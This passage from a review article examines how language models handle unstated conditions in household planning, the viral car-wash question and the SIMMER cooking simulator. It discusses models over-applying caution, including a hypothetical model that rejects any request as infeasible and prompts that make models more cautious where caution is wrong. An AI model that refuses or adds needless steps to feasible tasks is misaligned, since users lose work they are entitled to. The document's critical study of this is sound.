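| Second place: rules added to the prompt | 92.0% | 81.9% | 91% | 85% |
| First place: fine-tuned models | 94.3% | 82.6% | 99% | 98% |

Without extra help, the newer models did about as well in VirtualHome as those of 2024. In BEHAVIOR they beat GPT-4o by a wide margin but not o1-preview. None of them is from late 2026, and current models may do much better. Small open models lag far behind. In *Structured Self-Consistency* (2026), two models with 7 billion parameters completed 14% and 32% of the VirtualHome action tasks. Sampling several answers and combining them raised these rates to 33% and 36%.

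For every system in the VirtualHome table, the share of plans that ran is 7 to 14 percentage points higher than the share that reached the goal. The winners had far fewer plans that broke down, but their gap was still 10 to 12 points. The plans that ran but missed the goal contain latent failures. Misreading the instruction should not be the cause, because the model receives the goal in formal terms.

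Bao and colleagues conclude that the leading models fail because of a "human-simulator mismatch", not because they lack general knowledge. The winning team's results, which Pradeep and Sreekala (2025) presented in *Evaluator-Guided LLM Distillation for Embodied Agent Decision-Making*, support part of this conclusion. After fine-tuning on answers that the benchmark's checking software had approved, a model with only 0.6 billion parameters completed 98% of the BEHAVIOR action tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 72%. A model that small is unlikely to know more about homes than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it had learned what this simulator requires.

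But the term "mismatch" covers both requirements that exist in real homes and quirks of one simulator. Bao and colleagues give the example of an instruction to put the milk in the fridge, which leaves out walking to the fridge, opening the door and having a free hand. A robot in a real kitchen would need to meet these requirements too. Having to "put in" an apple rather than "drop" it is a quirk of the simulator. A high benchmark score reflects both kinds of knowledge, but only the first would carry over to a real home.

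The third-placed team, CtrlAct, raised its success on action sequences from 79% to 85% just by generating more plans and keeping the best. Evidently the model could write the right plan for some of the tasks it had failed, but only some of the time, as one would expect if it has the knowledge but uses it unreliably.

The second-placed team, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025, *EAI Challenge in NeurIPS 2025*), used written reminders, as Borro and colleagues had, but had GPT-5 write most of them. The team ran a model on the practice tasks and gave the checker's error logs to GPT-5, which added rules and checklists to the prompt. One rule was to open anything closed before interacting with it. The team checked the result and added a few rules of its own. The new prompt raised a large model's scores on all ten measures, by 2.4 to 33.7 points. The team spent about $21 on model use over the whole competition.

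In *Re2 Agent*, Chen, You and colleagues (2025) went further and let GPT-5 retry each task up to five times, with a summary of what had gone wrong. Their prompt also included a checklist of preconditions, such as whether a tool needs switching on. Their system averaged 86 in BEHAVIOR and 76 in VirtualHome across all four skills, compared with 73 and 61 for Gemini 2.5 Pro without help.

These rules are better evidence for written reminders than the faucet hint is, because the team tested them on hidden tasks. But the rules still depend on a checker that contains every rule of the simulator and reports which precondition failed. A robot at a real sink has no such checker, so a person or another system would have to notice that the plate was still dirty. Niu and colleagues also found that some problems in BEHAVIOR accept only one specific answer, and they saw no way to fix those without fitting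 the prompt to the individual problems.

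## The car wash question: testing whether models use an unstated condition

In February 2026 a Mastodon user who wanted to wash a car asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral's assistant all recommended walking, as Jo recounts in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

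The car wash question depends on one unstated condition, that the car must be at the car wash. It is far simpler than a household task because it involves no robot, no simulator with odd rules, and no long plan in which a model could lose track of things. A model that answers "walk" either doesn't know that a car must be present to be washed, or knows it and doesn't use it.

### A company's test of 53 models

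Opper, a company that sells access to other companies' models, put the question to 53 of them within days. As Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason, with no other instructions. On the first try, 11 models chose to drive. Opper then asked each model ten more times:

| Times the model chose "drive", out of 10 | Number of models | Examples |
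|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok-4 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 | GPT-5, GLM-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | Kimi K2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS-120B |
| 0 | 33 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, all Llama and Mistral models |

A model that guessed would be right about five times in ten, so the 33 models that never chose "drive" weren't guessing. Nearly all of them gave the reasons that 50 metres is a short walk and that walking saves fuel, which suggests that the distance led them to choose walking.

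Some of the right answers were accidental. On the first try, Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving on the grounds that producing the food to replace the calories burned by walking pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. In the ten later runs, it gave the same reason but recommended walking every time.

Opper also had a survey company, Rapidata, give 10,000 people the same two options, and 71.5% chose to drive. People got the question wrong about as often as GPT-5 did. Those who did surely know that a car wash needs a car, and most were probably answering quickly. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of missing knowledge, at least in people.

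Opper, the vendor that ran this test, sells tools for giving models better context, which is what Wunderlich recommends developers do. The basic result is still credible, because Opper released the data from every run and independent researchers have also found that most models choose to walk.

### Whether the question is fair

Many people objected that the question leaves out too much. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes a social media user who called it "stupid and unclear". A commenter in a Hacker News (2026) thread pointed out that the question doesn't rule out the car already being at the car wash, in which case the owner should walk.

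That reading is possible but strained, since a person who is thinking of driving presumably has the car with them. It also doesn't fit most of the models' explanations, which were about distance and fuel. One exception was Claude Opus 4.5's answer, which was to walk to the car wash and then drive the car through it.

A useful assistant has to handle requests that omit relevant facts. In the car wash question, the missing condition follows from the goal. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a set of 400 requests for advice, includes harder cases. For example, a refugee without papers may ask how to feed a family without mentioning the legal status that rules out the usual options. A model could always ask for clarification, but Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, expects that constant questions would drive users crazy.

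Another researcher there, Chris Hay, said that the models that fail are mostly small ones or ones with "thinking" switched off, meaning they don't reason at length before answering. The blogger Christopher Horrocks found some support for this in May 2026, in an informal test for *The Carwash Test, Part II*. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 chose to walk with thinking off and to drive with it on, but GPT-5.4 chose to walk both times. Horrocks asked only once per setting, which is weak evidence because a model's answers can vary. GPT-5, for example, gets the question right seven times in ten.

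### Naming the task before answering

Jo, an independent researcher, had built an interview-coaching app called InterviewMate and noticed that it answered "drive" when the standalone models answered "walk". To find out why, Jo tested different combinations of the parts of the app's prompt on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Jo ran each of the six versions 20 times, with the car wash 100 metres away.

| What the prompt contained besides the question | Chose to drive |
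|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| A role as an expert adviser | 0% |
| The role, plus facts about the user and the car | 30% |
| The role, plus a framework for reasoning | 85% |
| The role, the framework and the facts | 95% |
| All of these, plus background on why the car was dirty | 100% |

The prompt included the facts that the user, Sarah, was at home and her 2022 Honda Civic was in the driveway. These facts answer the Hacker News objection that the car might already be at the car wash. The model still recommended walking in 14 of 20 runs.

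The framework, called STAR, comes from advice on job interviews. It makes the model describe the situation, task, action and result, in that order. It adds no facts but makes the model write down the goal before it answers. In all 17 successful runs, the model wrote that the task was to get the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it wrote about getting the person there.

The gap between 30% and 85% is too large to be chance. Jo also credits the facts with a further 10 percentage points and the background with another 5, but these gains amount to two runs and one run. The results suggest that Sonnet 4.5 knew the condition but did not use it unless something made it spell out the goal. Its replies to a follow-up question support this. When asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, the model corrected itself in 95% of the runs with the bare prompt, though Jo admits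 that the question was leading.

This resembles the plate-washing experiment, where the model also had the relevant fact in its prompt and usually did not act on it.

Jo's follow-up two weeks later, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), tested the framework in the app's real prompt, which had grown to more than 60 lines. The model was now Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the framework in a 10-line prompt, it chose to drive in 100 of 100 runs. With the framework in the long prompt, it chose to drive in 0 of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

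Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to answer before it reasons. In a separate trial, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", then worked through the four steps, identified that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving.

This explanation is plausible, but Jo did not test it by deleting the instruction or moving the framework. The long prompt also had the model play a job candidate and limited the length of its answers, and either could have affected the results. Jo also did not run Sonnet 4.6 without the framework, and the newer model may have needed less help, so it is unclear how much the framework contributed to its perfect score.

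A household planner's prompt contains rules, an object list and solved examples, so it is more like Jo's long prompt than the short one. A reminder that works in a short test may therefore fail in a planner's prompt.

### Taking the condition away

All these tests share a weakness. A model might answer "drive" because it has worked out that the car must be there, or because it has learned that driving is the safe answer to such questions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, designed a method to tell these apart. (This is Yubo Li of Carnegie Mellon University, not the Li of *Embodied Agent Interface*.)

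The test starts with a scenario that offers two actions. The unstated condition requires one of them, such as driving, while an eye-catching detail suggests the other, such as walking because the place is near. In a second version, the condition no longer applies. If the user only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, the car can stay at home and walking is right.

The next step is to ask the model both versions many times and count how often it chooses the action that the condition requires. Let pA be that share when the condition applies, and pR the share when it has been removed. A good model has a high pA and a low pR. Li, Zhang and colleagues combine the two into a selectivity score, S, and a balanced score:

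```
S = pA − pR

balanced score = (pA + (1 − pR)) / 2 = (1 + S) / 2
```

The balanced score is simply the average of the model's accuracy on the two versions. For GPT-5.4, pA was 0.92 and pR was 0.31 on the main set of test pairs:

```
S = 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61

balanced score = (1 + 0.61) / 2 = 0.805
```

GPT-5.4 was 92% accurate on questions where the condition applies, but only about 80% accurate when the test also included questions where it doesn't. It acted on the condition in 31% of trials where it was absent (over-application), but missed it in only 8% of trials where it was present.

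A model that always answers "drive" would have pA = 1 and pR = 1. It would get perfect accuracy on the usual kind of test, but its S would be 0 and its balanced score 0.5, the same as for a model that guesses.

### How far away the car wash has to be

Li, Zhang and colleagues first studied the car wash question using seven open models whose internal probabilities they could read. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and recorded how strongly each model preferred walking. For comparison, they did the same with a trip to a coffee shop, where the right answer does depend on distance.

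If a model understood the condition, distance would not matter for the car wash, and it would prefer driving even at 10 metres. But in all seven models, the preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for both trips. The correlation between the two curves was between 0.80 and 0.97. The main difference was that the car wash curve was lower by a roughly constant amount:

```
preference(distance) = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

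preference for car wash ≈ preference for coffee shop − constant
```

At 10 metres, for example, Qwen3-32B's preference for walking was 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash. The lower figure still means that the model gave "walk" about 130 times the probability of "drive". Needing the car made driving more likely, but not likely enough. The next table gives the shortest tested distance at which each model preferred to drive:

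| Model | To the coffee shop | To the car wash |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 500 m | 10 m |

GPT-OSS-120B is the only model that gets the car wash right at every distance. Yet its car wash curve also falls with distance, so it seems to succeed because it has little preference for walking in the first place. Its success is also fragile. In Opper's test, which used slightly different wording and a distance of 50 metres, it chose to drive in only one of ten runs.

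Li, Zhang and colleagues read the probabilities at the point where the model had to answer, without letting it write any reasoning first. The curves therefore describe only the models' immediate answers, and the same models might do better if they could write out their reasoning.

The unstated condition had more influence in a similar test about carrying a heavy purchase home, where four of six models chose correctly at every distance. The models evidently give some conditions more weight than others.

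### Five hundred prompts and a hundred pairs

To see how widespread the problem is, Li, Zhang and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a test of 500 prompts. It includes 142 basic scenarios in which an unstated condition applies, and it covers shopping, travel, medicine and other everyday matters. They ran each prompt ten times on each of 14 models and used another language model to judge the answers.

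The 14 models averaged 84.2% on those scenarios. As in the distance test, accuracy depended on the strength of the misleading detail. On 19 scenarios that had three versions of the detail, accuracy was 70.0% with the strongest, 76.1% with the medium and 84.3% with the weakest.

HOB is less suitable for measuring over-application because the versions without the condition often differ from the originals in other ways, including length, which differs by about ten words on average. Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs in which the two versions are almost identical. One pair changes only "couch" to "lamp", since a person can carry a lamp home but not a couch.

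They had five people judge each version of 141 candidate scenarios. They kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on the better action in each version, and if two further reviewers agreed that only the intended fact had changed. Ten models then answered each question seven times by choosing option A or B, so software could read the answers without a judge. The models are listed by balanced score:

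| Model | pA (condition applies) | pR (condition removed) | Selectivity S | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.897 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.857 |
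| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.826 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 |

All ten models over-applied conditions more often than they missed them. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed one, but it usually chose the cautious action in 19 of the 100 scenarios where it was unnecessary. It ranks first on pA alone and fourth on the balanced score.

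The human scores are probably a little too high, because the same people's answers decided which scenarios to keep. This selection also makes it hard to compare them with the 71.5% in Opper's survey. The car wash scenario seems to have been dropped, since its number in HOB, A1-001, is on the list of candidates that failed validation even after a rewrite. Li, Zhang and colleagues do not report which requirement it failed. Raters may have disagreed about the answer, which would give the ambiguity objection some support, or they may have found the wording unnatural.

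The next table compares types of condition. The HOB column gives the average accuracy of the 14 models when the condition applied, and the CORE-100 columns pool the results of the ten models.

| Type of condition | Example | HOB accuracy | CORE-100 pA | CORE-100 pR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An object must be at the destination | The car at the car wash | 61.5% | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| The method must be capable of the job | Carrying a sofa on foot | 91.0% | 0.92 | 0.21 |
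| A precondition must hold | Driving on a flat tire | 93.3% | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| The place must offer the service | Tire repair at a gas station | 83.9% | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| The time or procedure must be right | The store is closed | 81.7% | 1.00 | 0.28 |

Models miss the first type far more often than the others, but they over-apply all five about equally often. GPT-5.4 chose correctly in 47% of its answers to the 16 CORE-100 scenarios of the first type, compared with 100% for the other types. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 16 right every time, so some models had already overcome this weakness by July 2026. Sixteen scenarios is a small sample, but models show the same weakness on HOB.

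Household plans depend on many conditions of this type. The kettle has to be at the faucet, and the plate has to be at the sink. A planner with GPT-5.4's weakness could easily send the robot to the sink without the plate. But a robot's task list usually names the object to move, which the car wash question does not, so planners may do better than these scores suggest.

### Reminders and general prompts

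Li, Zhang and colleagues also tested adding a clause that stated the missing condition, such as that the couch is too heavy to carry, but not the answer. To check that any improvement came from the fact and not the extra words, they compared this with adding an irrelevant clause of similar length about the colour of the couch's cover.

Stating the fact raised accuracy by 16 percentage points more than adding the irrelevant clause for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B. The gain for the other seven models was at most 7 points, mostly because they had little room to improve. The irrelevant clause made almost no difference. Stating the fact therefore mainly helps models that would otherwise miss it, and, as with the faucet reminder, somebody has to know in advance which fact to add.

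A general instruction would avoid that problem, because it could go into every prompt. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested three such instructions on four models: think step by step, list the conditions necessary for the goal, and break the goal into steps or resources. Across these 12 comparisons, all specified in advance, the only reliable gain in selectivity was 0.041, for DeepSeek R1 when told to break down the goal. Six estimates were negative.

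Instructing GPT-5.4 to list conditions raised its accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points when a condition applied, but increased over-application by 4.9 points. The instruction mostly made the model more cautious, including where caution was wrong.

A fourth prompt, which told the model to imagine that the most obvious resource or place in the question was unavailable, had a much worse effect on DeepSeek R1. R1's accuracy when the condition applied barely changed, but over-application rose by 31 points and selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53. A test without the second version of each question would not have detected this.

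These results are hard to reconcile with Jo's 85%. Breaking a goal into steps is quite similar to naming the task, yet it raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by just 0.4 points when the condition applied. GPT-5.4's misses were all in the 16 scenarios where an object had to be at the destination, so its score on those can have risen only from 47% to about 50%.

The answer format may explain the difference. CORE-100 requires the choice on the first line, so a model that doesn't think privately first must choose before it can list anything. Jo's second study suggests that this order can cancel the benefit of a reasoning framework. Li, Zhang and colleagues did not test the prompts with the answer at the end, so "think step by step" may still help when the steps come first. Jo tested only a question where the condition applied, so the framework may also have made Claude more cautious in general.

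It makes sense to ask a household planner for its reasoning before its action. Prompts that make a model predict the consequences of each step follow the same idea.

### Why a test needs both kinds of question

The gap between ordinary accuracy and the balanced score depends only on the two types of error:

```
pA − balanced score = (over-application − misses) / 2
```

An ordinary test therefore overstates the ability of any model that over-applies conditions more often than it misses them. That was true of all ten models on CORE-100, by 4 to 11 percentage points. A prompt can also seem to work on such a test when it has only made the model more cautious.

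In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that nobody could carry out as asked, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and included numbers that could prompt a model to calculate an answer. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 12 models but avoided the trap in only 54.8% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%. The researchers kept the requests that had fooled a strong model during development, so these figures are a poor guide to how often models fail in everyday use.

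Wu and colleagues told two models to check first whether the task was feasible, and this substantially improved both models' scores. But every request in the set was impossible, so a model that rejected everything with a plausible explanation would score well. Without a matching set of feasible requests, it is unclear whether the instruction made the models better at recognizing impossible requests or just more likely to reject any request.

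The same doubt applies to the faucet reminder in the plate-washing experiment. Researchers can easily address it by pairing each task that needs a step with a nearly identical one that doesn't, such as putting away a clean plate instead of washing a dirty one, and counting how often the planner turns on the faucet anyway.

The grader's instructions can also distort the results. Li, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers whose correctness they already knew. When its instructions mentioned the original condition, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong on questions where the condition had been removed. When its instructions gave only the question, the correct answer and the response, it graded all 480 answers correctly. A simulator that checks the final state of the home avoids this problem, as long as its checks also catch unnecessary steps.

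### Whether the models know the condition

Two of these studies also tried to find out whether models that fail have the relevant knowledge. Wu and colleagues took cases in which a model had noticed the problem with an impossible request but complied anyway, and asked about the underlying fact without the misleading task. All four models they tested answered correctly more than 90% of the time. However, most models more often failed without noticing the problem, and the study did not retest those failures, which might include some real gaps in knowledge.

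Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, trained a simple classifier to judge from the internal activity of two open models whether the condition applied. It was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, but its output was only weakly related to the models' answers. They conclude that the models have the knowledge but fail to use it.

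The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is weaker than for the second, because the two versions of each question came from HOB and often differ a lot in wording. The classifier could have been picking up on words such as "gift card". Repeating the experiment with the nearly identical pairs in CORE-100 would be more convincing.

In a second experiment, Li, Krishnan and Padman gave a model a prompt that stated the condition, copied part of its internal state, and inserted the copy while the same model answered a prompt that left the condition out. This strongly shifted Qwen3-14B towards the right answer but had no effect on GPT-OSS-20B. The same wrong answer may therefore have at least two different causes.

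They also report that general prompts, such as asking the model to list preconditions, increase over-application by around 40 percentage points on average. On CORE-100, the same prompt raised it by at most 5 points. Much of the larger figure is probably due to the grading, since a single language model judged all the answers, and such judges are least reliable on questions where the condition is absent. The smaller figure is therefore safer to use.

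### Models released since July 2026

Li, Zhang and colleagues collected their CORE-100 answers in July 2026, and nobody seems to have published a car wash test of any model released since. The best earlier models were close to the human raters, with DeepSeek V4 Pro slightly above them, so newer models may well have reached that level.

The original question can no longer show whether a model uses the unstated condition. Danilevsky told IBM that models have learned the answer because it is all over the web, along with the question. When Horrocks tested DeepSeek R1 in April 2026, it worked out the right answer, then treated the question as a riddle and answered "walk". By May it answered "drive", and Horrocks could not tell whether the developers had fixed the reasoning or the question had appeared in its training data. New pairs of questions would avoid this problem, because a model that has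 only memorised "drive" will also give that answer when the user just wants a gift card.

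## Cooking plans checked step by step in a simulated kitchen

A plan for cooking dinner can have dozens of unstated conditions, compared with one in the car wash question, and some concern things nobody can see, such as bacteria on a chopping board. In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) built a simulated kitchen that tracks such things and had six language models write plans for 100 dishes. The best model wrote only 17 plans without an error.

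### How the checker runs a plan

SIMMER consists of rules for 77 actions and 262 objects, which Lu and colleagues took from cooking guides on the websites wikiHow and Instructables. It has no graphics. The rule for grabbing something, for example, requires an empty hand. Each object has fixed properties, a starting place and states that can change. A chicken breast, for instance, starts out raw and whole in the fridge. GPT-5.4, which was also one of the six models tested, drafted most of these definitions, and the researchers corrected them.

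A dish takes 26.6 actions on average. The model's prompt gives the goal, the objects with their states and locations, the preconditions and effects of every action, and the rule that the agent can hold only one object at a time. The model must write the whole plan at once and end it by serving the dish.

The checker then goes through the plan line by line. If the agent tries to chop a lettuce that is still in the fridge, the checker records an immediate failure, which a real robot would notice because the action would not work. After each action, the checker updates its record of the kitchen, including facts that no precondition mentions, such as which surfaces raw meat has touched. After the last line, it checks the final state and records any contaminated, undercooked or unwashed food, or any appliance still on, as a latent failure.

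The following plan, a simplified version of the paper's main example, shows why the audit is necessary:

| Action | Can the agent do it? | Cutting board | Vegetables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Slice raw chicken on the board | Yes | Contaminated | Clean |
| 2. Cook the chicken | Yes | Contaminated | Clean |
| 3. Slice vegetables on the same board | Yes | Contaminated | Contaminated |
| 4. Mix the vegetables into a salad | Yes | Contaminated | Contaminated |
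| 5. Serve | Yes | Contaminated | Contaminated |

A simulator that checked only preconditions would not detect any error in this plan. The agent could have avoided the problem by washing the board after step 1 or by slicing the vegetables first. Lu and colleagues call the failure irreversible because no later action can make the salad safe, whereas a cook who forgets to salt the soup can add salt later. Their checker does not count contamination if the agent later cooks the food.

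The paper describes an immediate failure as blocking the action, but its published pseudocode records the failure, applies the action's effects anyway and moves on to the next line. One plan can therefore contain several failures of both kinds.

### What the six models got wrong

The table gives the number of plans out of 100. The column for plans without an immediate failure follows from the paper's figures.

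| Model | No errors | No immediate failure | At least one latent failure | At least one irreversible failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 | 34 | 32 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 26 | 56 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 15 | 29 | 28 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 4 | 48 | 36 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1 | 1 | 46 | 34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 1 | 52 | 45 |

The share of error-free plans may understate how well the models would do in practice, because most of the errors are immediate failures. A robot could react to these by trying something else, but it could not react to latent failures. Of the plans that would have run from start to finish, 13 of GPT-5.4's 26 and 17 of Gemini 3 Flash's 34 contained a latent failure.

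Nearly all of Claude Opus 4.6's latent failures were irreversible (1.03 of 1.06 per plan), compared with about half of GPT-5.4's (0.55 of 1.11). This suggests that GPT-5.4 more often made correctable mistakes, such as leaving the stove on, while Opus rarely made these but often contaminated food.

Lu and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort and switched off the thinking mode of Llama and Qwen. The scores therefore show what these models, as of March 2026, produced with little or no extended reasoning.

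### Missing knowledge or poor state tracking

The most common immediate failure was ignoring the limits of the agent's body. A plan would have the agent grab an egg while it was holding a bowl, or slice a lemon without picking up the knife. In the egg example, the model evidently lost track of what the agent was holding rather than lacking knowledge, because the prompt included the rule about holding one object at a time. A robot with two arms could hold both the egg and the bowl, so some of these failures are specific to the simulator, like the trouble with the toothpaste tube in VirtualHome.

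Other immediate failures, such as opening a fridge that is already open or pouring from an empty container, also suggest poor state tracking. Fewer involved objects that did not exist or actions that an object did not allow, such as pouring a solid.

Latent failures are harder to attribute. The most common type was contamination that spread unnoticed. In one plan by GPT-5.4, the agent grabs raw bacon at step 14, cooks it, and picks up bread at step 46 with unwashed hands. To avoid this mistake, a planner needs both the knowledge that raw bacon leaves bacteria on hands and a way to keep track, over 32 steps, of the agent having touched it. The plan doesn't show which of the two was missing.

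Some latent failures involved preconditions that recipes never mention because writers expect cooks to know them. The paper's example is washing a dirty eggshell before cracking the egg. These failures look more like missing knowledge, although the prompt listed the egg as dirty, which was a clue.

Models also left things on or open once the dish was done. The bacon plan ended with the stove still on. Current models probably all have the fact that cooks turn off stoves, and the stove's final state is easy to work out, so the model more likely stopped because it had reached the goal. Bachner and Gamliel found the same omission in two planning programs that have no everyday knowledge. Asked to put an opened beer on the table, both produced a seven-step plan that left the fridge open, because closing it wasn't needed to reach the goal. Claude 4.5 Sonnet added the missing step without a specific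 hint. The planning programs also closed the fridge when the researchers gave them a small reward for a closed fridge.

Two people independently sorted SIMMER's latent failures into these three types, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.716 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They disagreed mainly over whether a failure was a case of spreading contamination or of an unmentioned precondition. Even with the whole plan to read, they found it hard to tell a lapse in tracking from a neglected norm.

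### Three prompts that helped GPT-5.4

Lu and colleagues tried three ways of prompting GPT-5.4 to write better plans without any feedback from the kitchen. In one, they added examples of latent failures to the prompt. In another, called Self-Refine, the model wrote a draft and then corrected it using a checklist, which covered raw meat, unwashed vegetables, and whether the stove and the water were off at the end. They call their own method "counterfactual foresight simulation". It makes the model go through a series of checks before it commits to each action:

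- what the agent is holding, where it is, and what is open or switched on
- whether the action's preconditions hold
- what the action will change
- whether it creates a food safety hazard

The model must revise any action that fails a check, and at the end it must confirm that everything is in a safe state. The table also includes two methods that do get feedback after each action, Inner Monologue and ReAct:

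| Method, with GPT-5.4 | Plans with no errors | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan | Irreversible failures per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 13% | 1.75 | 1.11 | 0.55 |
| Examples of latent failures | 32% | 1.06 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Self-review | 35% | 1.22 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Checking each step | 54% | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Inner Monologue (feedback) | 15% | 0.28 | 1.91 | 0.81 |
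| ReAct (feedback) | 10% | 0.06 | 1.98 | 0.76 |

Checking each step gave by far the most error-free plans, but its advantage over self-review was mainly that it led to fewer immediate failures. The two prompts did about equally well on latent failures, which appeared in 14 of GPT-5.4's plans after self-review and 17 with step-by-step checking. Claude Opus 4.6 had 16 and 20 such plans, respectively.

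The checking prompt changed the order of the bacon plan. The agent now handled the bread and parmesan first and didn't touch the bacon until step 27, so it did not need to wash its hands in between. It also switched off the stove before serving.

The comparison with the plain prompt is not quite fair, because Lu and colleagues also raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from low to high and turned on extended thinking for Opus when they used the checking prompt. Latent failures per plan fell by 69% for GPT-5.4 and 72% for Opus, but by only 26% for Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, whose settings stayed the same. The extra reasoning probably accounts for part of the larger drops, although stronger models may also make better use of the prompt.

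Even without extra reasoning, the prompt increased DeepSeek's error-free plans from 1 to 26. But among the smaller models, Llama 3.3 70B still produced no error-free plans, and Qwen 3.5 27B produced one.

The paper's main results imply that GPT-5.4 made 0.77 fewer latent failures per plan with the checking prompt, but its significance test gives a reduction of 0.58. The paper doesn't explain the difference, though either figure is a clear improvement.

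### State tracking and safety checks fix different failures

To find out which part of the checking prompt did the work, Lu and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 with only the state tracking and with only the safety checks:

| Failures per plan | Plain prompt | State tracking only | Safety checks only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 1.75 | 0.69 | 1.57 | 0.47 |
| Latent | 1.11 | 1.13 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
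| Irreversible | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

State tracking cut immediate failures by 61% but had no effect on latent ones, while safety checks halved latent failures and barely affected immediate ones. These results are quite good evidence that the two kinds of failure have different causes. A model that carefully tracks where everything is will stop trying to pick up eggs with a full hand, but it won't wash the cutting board unless something makes it treat a dirty board as a problem.

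Adding state tracking to the safety checks lowered latent failures further, from 0.55 to 0.34 per plan, probably because checking for contamination still requires a record of what the raw meat has touched.

### Why error messages did not help

Before SIMMER, a common remedy for bad plans was to let the agent try an action, then report any error to the language model and ask it for a correction. Raman, Cohen and colleagues tested this in *CAPE* on 100 household tasks in VirtualHome, using OpenAI models from the GPT-3 generation. When an action failed, their software added a message to the prompt. The simplest message was "Task Failed". The most detailed named the action and the unmet precondition, for example that the agent could not walk to the shoes because it was sitting down. The model then proposed a corrective step, such as standing up.

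With the method of Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 73% of plans could run from start to finish. Raman and colleagues built on that method and raised the share to between 96% and 99%. But when five people judged whether each plan accomplished its task, the share they rated correct rose only from 38% to 50% at best. The correctness percentages are rough because the judges often disagreed. Still, a method that never chose an impossible action scored 100% on running and 29% on correctness, so plans that run are evidently not much more likely to be right.

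More detailed messages, which named the unmet precondition and gave three examples of corrected errors, raised correctness to 47%, from 41% with the bare message. Changing how the software matched the model's words to permitted actions added the last few points. On a real one-armed robot, the same approach made every plan executable and half of them correct, though in only 12 trials.

SIMMER shows that plans can run and still contain errors. ReAct has the model alternate between reasoning and acting, and Inner Monologue feeds the results of each action back into the prompt. With these methods, GPT-5.4's plans had almost no immediate failures, but latent failures rose from 1.11 per plan to 1.98 with ReAct and 1.91 with Inner Monologue. The share of error-free plans barely changed.

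Lu and colleagues give two reasons. Contaminating a board, like heating an empty kettle, triggers no error message. Correcting blocked actions also adds steps, and each added step is another chance to touch something with dirty hands.

ReAct may also have more latent failures because an agent that chooses one action at a time is more likely to leave the stove on than a model that writes the whole plan at once. About three quarters of its extra latent failures were reversible, a category that includes leaving appliances on. The paper doesn't break the failures down far enough to confirm this explanation.

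Agents that use software tools behave similarly. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) tested agents on tools that sometimes failed, either with an error message or silently, by returning a plausible but wrong value. It reports that agents reused the wrong value in a later step in 42.2% of silent failures (55.9% for GPT-5.4), and never when there was an error message.

### Whether the checking prompt supplies the answer

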